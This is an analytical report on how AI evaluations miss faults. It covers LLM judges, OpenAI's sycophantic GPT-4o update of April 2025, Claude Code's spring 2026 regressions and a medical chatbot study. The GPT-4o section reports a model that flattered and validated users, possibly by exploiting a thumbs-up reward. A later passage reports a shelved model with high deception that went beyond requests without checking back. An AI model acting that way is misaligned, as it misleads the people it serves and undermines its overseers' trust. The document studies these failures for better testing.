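Grading by hand takes a lot of time, and people miss defects. Jain and colleagues needed about 200 hours to label the feedback from five models, or about 40 hours per model. In the coffee study, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found nine, and eight of these were the same.

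Human labels from earlier versions can reduce the labelling needed for later tests. Jain and colleagues used people's labels for five models to estimate the judges' error rates, and then predicted the share of valid feedback with a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points. Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which combining a judge with a small labelled set gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

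Even a judge that raises many false alarms can help people find bad answers. In the example with a 1% failure rate, the judge flags 367 of 10,000 answers. Someone who reads all of them will find 70 bad answers, compared with three or four in a random sample of the same size. At five minutes per answer, either job takes about 31 hours. Zhang and colleagues recommend using judges in a similarly limited way, as a cheap, constant check for the return of known faults, while people keep reading conversations to find new ones.

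Teams can also have people review the cases where the judge is uncertain, along with a random sample of the rest, as two of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues did. Or they can run several judges and have people review the answers that the judges grade differently.

These signals work only if judges tend to be uncertain when they are wrong. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) says overconfidence in LLM judges is well documented. The Trust or Escalate framework offers statistical guarantees for judges' verdicts, but it needs human labels and works only when the judge is choosing between two answers.

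The random sample of confident passes therefore matters, but it has to be large to find rare failures. In the same example, 30 bad answers remain among the 9,633 that the judge passed. An expert who reads 100 of those passes will find no bad answers about three times out of four. The expert is probably more likely to find them by reading passes from conversations that ended in a complaint or involved a newly added feature.

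## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good scores, uneasy testers

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. The company had run automatic tests, expert spot checks, safety tests and an A/B test beforehand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published on 2 May, explains why none of them stopped the release.

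OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and spent the weekend watching usage and feedback. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night because it was the fastest way to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that preceded the postmortem, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

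### How useful changes may have added up to flattery

The fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

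OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. It scores the model's answers using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

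Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change moves 20% of the weight to user ratings, the frank answer still scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size would have the same result by itself. Together, the two changes give user ratings 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

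OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that the company had given too much weight to the conversations users liked. Lambert (2025), a researcher who works on this kind of training, suspects in his commentary *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the thumbs-up signal was too easy for the model to exploit. These accounts are compatible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

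### What the first three checks found

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet added tests for them to the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

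A failed safety evaluation could block a release. These evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm and how it answered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan isn't malicious, and a model can endorse the plan without breaking any rule about dangerous content. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. The postmortem gives no safety scores for the update, but the model presumably passed, since OpenAI runs the safety evaluations before an A/B test.

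Experienced model designers carried out the spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some said the new version "felt" slightly off.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

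Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became part of the formal test results. The difference still matters, because a release manager can do little with a vague feeling that something is off but would know how to test a complaint about excessive validation. For example, staff could have given the old and new versions fifty bad business plans and counted how many each endorsed.

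### What an A/B test misses

For the last check, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of real users. It compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company tried a handful of candidate versions this way. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

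The A/B test may have accurately measured how much people liked HH, but a flattering model can do well on all of its measures. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked HH without showing whether they liked it for a good reason.

OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, chosen among the finished candidates partly by what users preferred, and then treated that preference as a reason to release the chosen model. The A/B test was therefore much less independent of the training than it appeared. If flattery earns good ratings, each of these steps favours a more flattering model.

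Return visits are also an ambiguous measure of quality. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But it means an increase in daily use could come from people who are doing badly as well as from people who find the product helpful.

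Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If the new version reinforced the delusions of all seven, the average rating would barely change, or might even rise, because people often like being told they are right.

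The trial was also short compared with the way people use ChatGPT. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions change over time. Compliments that are pleasant at first may become irritating when repeated over many answers. That could help explain why people in the trial liked HH while the most vocal users complained almost immediately after release. It may also be that most users continued to like it and only a minority complained. Social media complaints can reveal a fault, but they are a poor measure of how many people object to it.

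Finally, an A/B test compares a new version only with the one it would replace. GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI probably compared HH with GG, which would mean it tested a very sycophantic model against a somewhat sycophantic one. Over a series of such tests, a company can make its product steadily more flattering while each new version appears to be an improvement.

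OpenAI's staff caught the extreme form of the problem within days, but GG, which had a milder form, had been in use for about a month. OpenAI put GG back because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why OpenAI followed the numbers

Some expert testers had subjective doubts about the update, but its evaluations were good and its A/B test was successful, so OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold it. OpenAI released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on the postmortem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers the biggest mistake to be that OpenAI trusted the scores over the vibe checks.

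Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a lab checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked good for this one. Models often feel odd, and the cause can be very hard to find. For example, many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 behaved strangely compared with its predecessor, but the problems were minor. Researchers also build their careers on improving measurable results, so they are inclined to trust a score over an impression.

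The number of good scores should have carried less weight than it did. A hundred tests of mathematics, coding and general helpfulness provide almost no evidence about sycophancy if none of them measures it. The testers' impressions, though weak evidence, did bear on sycophancy. Good scores can resolve a tester's concern only if the tests could have detected the problem.

OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days while the testers collected examples of what bothered them, or kept it in a small trial and read conversations about personal problems, rather than releasing it to everyone or abandoning it. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A delay would have done little harm compared with a faulty release to hundreds of millions of people.

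### How often is unease a false alarm?

OpenAI concluded that it should give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing, and be more critical of measurements that conflict with them. That is a reasonable response to this failure, but a single case chosen because it went badly can't show how much to trust testers in general. If testers feel uneasy about half of all models, including the good ones, their unease about HH was only weak evidence of a problem.

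Suppose that one update in twenty has a serious fault that the scores miss, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of those faulty updates. If they also feel uneasy about 5% of the sound ones, an uneasy verdict is right 46% of the time:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.46$$

If testers feel uneasy about half of the sound updates, the chance that an update they feel uneasy about is faulty falls to about 8%. Delaying every such update could still be sensible. Assuming the delay is long enough to find the fault, it is worthwhile at 46% if releasing a faulty update does more than about twice as much harm as a delay. At 8%, the faulty release has to do about thirteen times as much harm.

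OpenAI has not published the figures needed for this calculation. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the postmortem describes the testers' reactions only to the last. It would be especially useful to know whether they objected to GG. If they did, OpenAI ignored two warnings, and if not, the testers missed a milder form of the same fault.

The company could find out how reliable its testers are with fairly little effort. Before each release, every tester could record whether they would delay it, how confident they are and what bothers them. A month later, the company could compare these notes with complaints and measured faults. It would have to include updates that caused no trouble, and check delayed updates for the suspected fault, or it would again be learning only from releases that failed. Recording the verdicts in advance also prevents testers from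 remembering their doubts as clearer than they were.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws as grounds to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, in some cases, to let users opt in to "alpha" tests of new versions.

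OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests within a few months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a test on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. Early A/B tests, which now measured sycophancy as well as users' reactions to it, found sycophantic answers 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

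These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the graders used in training and testing miss the same subtle flattery, the model could learn to flatter people in ways that neither detects. Blind ratings by people who didn't help design the score would be a useful check.

GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it.

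OpenAI created further evaluation sets in October 2025 as part of a project with more than 170 mental health experts. There is less evidence about the alpha phase, which the company had promised only for some launches. The live trials it describes in the GPT-5 system card are A/B tests.

Commercial pressure to favour popular versions continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

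OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that behaviour can now block a launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what people asked without checking back for instructions. In early 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. But deception by a powerful agent is much more serious than an irritating tone, so this decision doesn't show that OpenAI would delay a popular model because testers disliked its personality.

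A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update despite a poor result on one of its own safety tests. The system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes the test as long conversations about self-harm in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers. The share of the model's messages that broke the safety policy rose from 3.3% with the previous version to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI went ahead because it saw no increase in bad responses in its live experiments, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results differed.

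This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The live experiments measured harmful responses rather than whether people liked the model, and OpenAI had made the simulated conversations harder than normal use. The new version also did better on the test than the May 2026 version, which had broken the policy in 14.8% of its messages. However, live experiments can easily miss changes in rare events. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of those with a bad response triples from 1% to 3%. Among 100,000 conversations, OpenAI would expect to see three with a bad response instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

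## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes that passed the tests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, got worse for many of its users in March and April 2026. The trouble came from three changes to the software and settings around the models, whereas OpenAI's faulty release a year earlier had been a new version of a model. Anthropic had tested all three changes before release, and its postmortem dated 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes each one.

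The faults affected companies that build on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making other agents, so some deployers had problems they did not cause. They did not affect companies that call Anthropic's models directly.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

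### A lower default effort

Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons about a task. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic brought the model Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

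In Anthropic's internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster responses on most tasks, and it avoided the occasional very long waits. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to people. A small average loss can be large for some users. Suppose medium effort does as well as high effort on 90% of tasks but solves only 40% of the hardest 10%, down from 60%. The average drops by two points, yet a programmer who mostly brings hard problems gets a third fewer of them solved.

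Usage data would also have been inconclusive. Anthropic added a startup notice and a more visible selector so that people could switch back, but most stayed on medium effort. An analyst who counted only the switches might have concluded that medium suited nearly everyone.

### A bug that needed an hour's break

With each request, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. This lets the model see why it made an edit. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, the server keeps a temporary copy of its work, called a cache. The cache expires if the user is inactive for long enough, and the next request costs more because the server has to process the whole conversation again.

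On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to make the first request after an idle period cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it removed the reasoning again on every later turn until the session ended, keeping only the most recent block.

For example, a developer might ask Claude Code to repair a payment form, then go to lunch. After the developer returns, the model might work out that it mustn't rename a function because another program uses it. A few turns later, that reasoning would be gone, and the model might rename the function anyway. Users described the assistant as forgetful and repetitive, and noticed odd choices of tools. Repeatedly removing the reasoning also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some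 users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product through a user's task), automated verification and dogfooding. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published less than three weeks before the bug, the company already used a team of reviewing agents to check nearly every proposed change to its code.

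To catch this bug, a test had to let more than an hour pass and then continue for at least two turns. A test that stopped after the first turn would have passed, because the software was supposed to remove the old reasoning at that point. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends end-to-end tests above all others because they exercise the whole feature, so a broken one is unlikely to pass. But end-to-end tests cover only the sequences of actions that somebody thought to include.

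Osmani also recommends property tests, which might have worked better here. The developer writes down a rule that must always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For this feature, the rule could be that every request contains all the reasoning since the last long break. The inputs would be random sequences of messages and pauses, with a simulated clock to avoid hour-long waits. The developer would still have to realise that pauses matter, but wouldn't have to guess which sequence breaks the rule.

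### Why staff use did not reveal it

Anthropic relies heavily on dogfooding, giving new features to its own employees before anyone else. Two unrelated experiments made this bug harder to find. One, which ran only for staff, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

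Staff can find a fault only if they run the same software as customers and use it in a similar way. Some customers routinely left sessions idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The software developer Willison (2026) had eleven such sessions. An employee who starts a new session for each task would never trigger the bug, and one with no usage limit wouldn't notice it using up customers' limits.

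People also tolerate many faults in a product that is often unpredictable. When a coding agent forgets something, an employee may blame the prompt or the model and carry on, rather than report it as they would a calculator that gave the wrong sum.

After finding the bug, Anthropic reran its automated review on the changes that had caused it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The extra repositories probably mattered because the bug arose from the way Claude Code, the model's reasoning feature and Anthropic's servers worked together. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than everyday review because Anthropic already knew that these changes contained a bug. The test also doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound changes.

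### Two word limits

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. While preparing Claude Code for the model's release, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It released the change with the model on 16 April.

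While investigating the other complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations, in which engineers remove one part of a system and measure what changes. They removed single lines from the system prompt, restoring each before removing the next, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the word limits in place. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April, four days after releasing them.

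A 3% drop could mean 30% more failures for someone who uses the product all day. If the assistant used to complete 90% of a set of tasks and the drop is three percentage points, failures rise from 10 in every 100 tasks to 13.

According to Anthropic, the word limits hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Ablation suits this kind of problem because it removes one line and keeps all the others. A team that added the new line to an old prompt could have missed the effect. But ablation can miss the effect of lines that overlap. If two lines both demand brevity, removing either one may change very little because the other still applies, so both look harmless.

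Testing many lines also produces false alarms. With 40 lines and ten evaluations, a team makes 400 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none, about 20 will do so by chance. The team should check any surprising result on new tasks. Anthropic's result was less likely to be a false alarm because the drop appeared with two models, although both presumably did the same tasks. Acting on a false alarm would also have done little harm here, since the company only had to delete a sentence.

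### How a three-point drop escapes a test suite

The score on a regression suite is an estimate, because a different selection of tasks would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic well before these incidents, sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. For independent tasks that the assistant passes or fails, the 95% margin is

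$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. With 200 tasks and a pass rate of 90%, the margin is about 4 points either way, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

A comparison of two versions is even less certain because both scores vary. Suppose the old version really succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 87%, and the team gives each a separate set of 200 tasks. The measured difference has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the drop only about 15% of the time.

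Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and often aim for 80%. The number of tasks needed for each version is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For pass rates of 90% and 87%, the formula gives roughly 1,770 tasks per version. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

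Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number. Tasks that are easy for both versions or too hard for both don't help the team choose between them. Their results cancel, so only the tasks where the versions differ add noise. The size of the reduction depends on how often they differ. Each row in the table is for a drop from 90% to 87%.

| Tasks only the old version passes | Tasks only the new version passes | Tasks needed for 80% power |
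|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | about 250 |
| 5% | 2% | about 600 |
| 8% | 5% | about 1,130 |
| 11.7% | 8.7% | about 1,770 |

In the last row, success on a task with one version doesn't help predict success with the other, so there is no saving. A small prompt edit should normally be closer to the upper rows, because the same model is doing the same work. Randomness in the model's answers raises the numbers again.

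A team can reduce that randomness by running every task several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less, because they can't make up for having only 198 questions.

Miller also warns about tasks that come in groups. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Accounting for this grouping made the margin of error about three times as wide. Coding suites can have the same weakness if they take many tasks from one repository. Suppose a suite has 200 tasks, ten from each of 20 repositories, and results within a repository have a correlation of 0.2. The suite then gives about as much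 information as 71 independent tasks, and the margin of error on a 90% score grows from 4 points to 7.

Published scores often ignore these complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors used to calculate margins of error in typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, adds that the same model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

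"No regressions" can therefore mean that the test was too small to find one. If two versions each score 90% on separate sets of 200 tasks, the new one could still be nearly 6 points worse. A more careful team would decide beforehand how large a drop it can accept, and release the change only if the results rule out a larger one. Most teams will need more tasks or a looser limit than they expected.

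Small drops can also add up. Five changes that each lower a product's score by one point would take it from 90% to 85%, and all five might pass a small test suite. Comparing each release with a fixed version from several months ago, as well as with the previous release, makes the accumulated loss easier to see.

Anthropic's first tests may have missed the effect of the word limits because the suite was too small to distinguish it from sampling error, or because the suite lacked tasks on which a short answer does harm, such as those where the model benefits from writing out a plan between tool calls. In the second case, more tasks of the same kind would not have helped, just as more of OpenAI's existing tests would not have made up for its lack of sycophancy tests. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks in its suites or the margin of error on the 3% result.

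### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's evaluations had missed a decline in quality once before. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run the models, so they affected companies that rent the models as well as Anthropic's own products.

The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and it affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got several bad answers in a row. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

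The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The third came from a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes left out the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on factors such as batch size and whether debugging tools were running.

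Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). For example, a coding agent might write a line with a stray Thai character, run the program, read the error message and correct the line. A test that checks only the finished program would record a pass, but the user waits longer, pays for the extra work and may reasonably feel that the product has got worse.

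A large fault may barely lower the pass rate if the model usually recovers from it. Suppose a fault disrupts 16% of tasks, and the model still completes nine out of ten of the disrupted tasks it would have completed without the fault. A pass rate of 90% then falls by only 1.4 points, and a team would need about 7,200 tasks per version to detect that drop if it tested each version on a separate set of tasks. The team would do better to record how many steps, retries and failed tool calls each task takes as well as the final result, since a fault like this should show up in those counts much sooner.

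Privacy rules slowed the investigation, as they had for the Microsoft developers Nahar and colleagues interviewed. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations that users haven't reported as feedback. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed community reports with helping it find and isolate the bugs.

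Anthropic responded by promising more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating feedback. It also added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who thought the emphasis on evaluations was a mistake and was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". His criticism was reasonable for at least the third fault, because a program can compare the approximate method with an exact one on thousands of inputs and report a failure whenever the top token differs, which is far quicker than waiting for a benchmark score to change.

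The promised checks might not have caught the faults of spring 2026. An evaluation that sends questions straight to the model's servers bypasses the part of Claude Code that removed the reasoning. If the evaluation also starts a new session for each task, it never leaves a session idle for an hour. In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

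In April 2026 Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the ablations, and make prompt changes easier to review. Changes that might make the product less intelligent would go through a trial period and wider testing, then be released gradually.

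Three months later, two members of the Claude Code team described some of the results in an interview, which Willison (2026) published as a transcript titled *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The system prompt now had a code owner, a person who must approve any change to it. Different models had different prompts, and the newest models' version was 80% shorter. Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change improved the product. Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence," and described a set of outside evaluations and a larger internal set.

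Most of those evaluations measured whether Claude could complete a fully described task. The team was also writing tests for behaviour that annoys people, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and then asking whether to continue. It ranked users' complaints and worked down the list, and Wu acknowledged that coverage was incomplete. This is a sensible way to build a regression suite, but each test is based on a fault that users have already encountered.

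When a change caused an incident, Anthropic likewise added that change to a test set for its automated reviewer, so that later versions of the reviewer would have to catch it.

New features still went to staff first, and were released only if enough employees used them regularly. This works well for testing optional features, but Anthropic can't learn much from it about a line in the system prompt, because employees can't use Claude Code without that line. Trying features on staff first also means that some employees won't be running the public version, which makes Anthropic's first promise harder to keep.

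*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives the most concrete later figures. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team undid about 20% more changes in total. Wang also describes releasing changes behind switches that the team can turn off quickly, and to one group of users before the rest.

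These results suggest that the team became better at handling a rapidly growing volume of code. They are weaker evidence about the kind of fault that caused trouble in the spring, because a team undoes a change only after someone has noticed and traced the problem, which took 15 days for the caching bug. The comparison also starts in June, after Anthropic had begun to change its process.

Meanwhile, people were reading less of the code. Claude writes about 90% of it, and Anthropic aims for most changes to need at most one person, who may be the author. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in the process is also Claude. In paddo's own work, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This evidence comes from one developer's logs, and another review by Claude might have found some of the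 same bugs. Anthropic could easily check this by giving the changes that caused its past incidents to another company's model and comparing that model's findings with Claude's.

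## Medical assistants: test questions, simulated users and real people

Claude Code's users noticed when it got worse, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never find out that the advice was wrong or that they left out an important symptom. User complaints are therefore an unreliable way to find faults in medical assistants, which makes testing before release more important. Developers usually test medical knowledge with questions from doctors' licensing exams, but a model can answer those well and still be of little help to a patient.

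### The same models, alone and with people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what to do about a medical problem described in writing. The team, based mostly at the University of Oxford, released a first version of the study in April 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. One group could chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o, another with Meta's Llama 3 and a third with Cohere's Command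 R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

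All three models date from 2024, so these scores do not show how well current chatbots perform. They are still useful for comparing ways of testing, because each test used the same models. Part of the gap, however, comes from the inputs and the scoring. The models received a doctor's complete description of the case, which few patients could write. A response also counted as correct if it included any one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

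### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers searched the conversations to see whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because people told them too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could suggest.

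The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

People lost more accuracy after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at most about half of the people who saw a relevant condition included it in their answer. The choice was difficult because only 34% of the conditions that the models mentioned were relevant. People filtered out few of the irrelevant ones, and only 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were relevant.

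An exam question can't test either of these steps, because it supplies all the facts and ends when the model answers. The result for a patient also depends on what they tell the model and what they do with the reply. Improving the model's medical knowledge may therefore help less than a developer expects. If a better model mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and people still kept only half of the correct suggestions, fewer than 48% of people would end up with a correct suggestion.

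### How well cheaper tests predicted the result

To check this, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. For each combination of model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, so a developer couldn't have used the exam scores to predict which scenarios users would do badly on. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

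The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users and ran 300 conversations with the same scenarios and the same three chatbots. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

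Simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted where real people would struggle. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores showed no relationship. These estimates are rough because each is based on ten scenarios, but they give a developer little reason to trust this kind of simulation.

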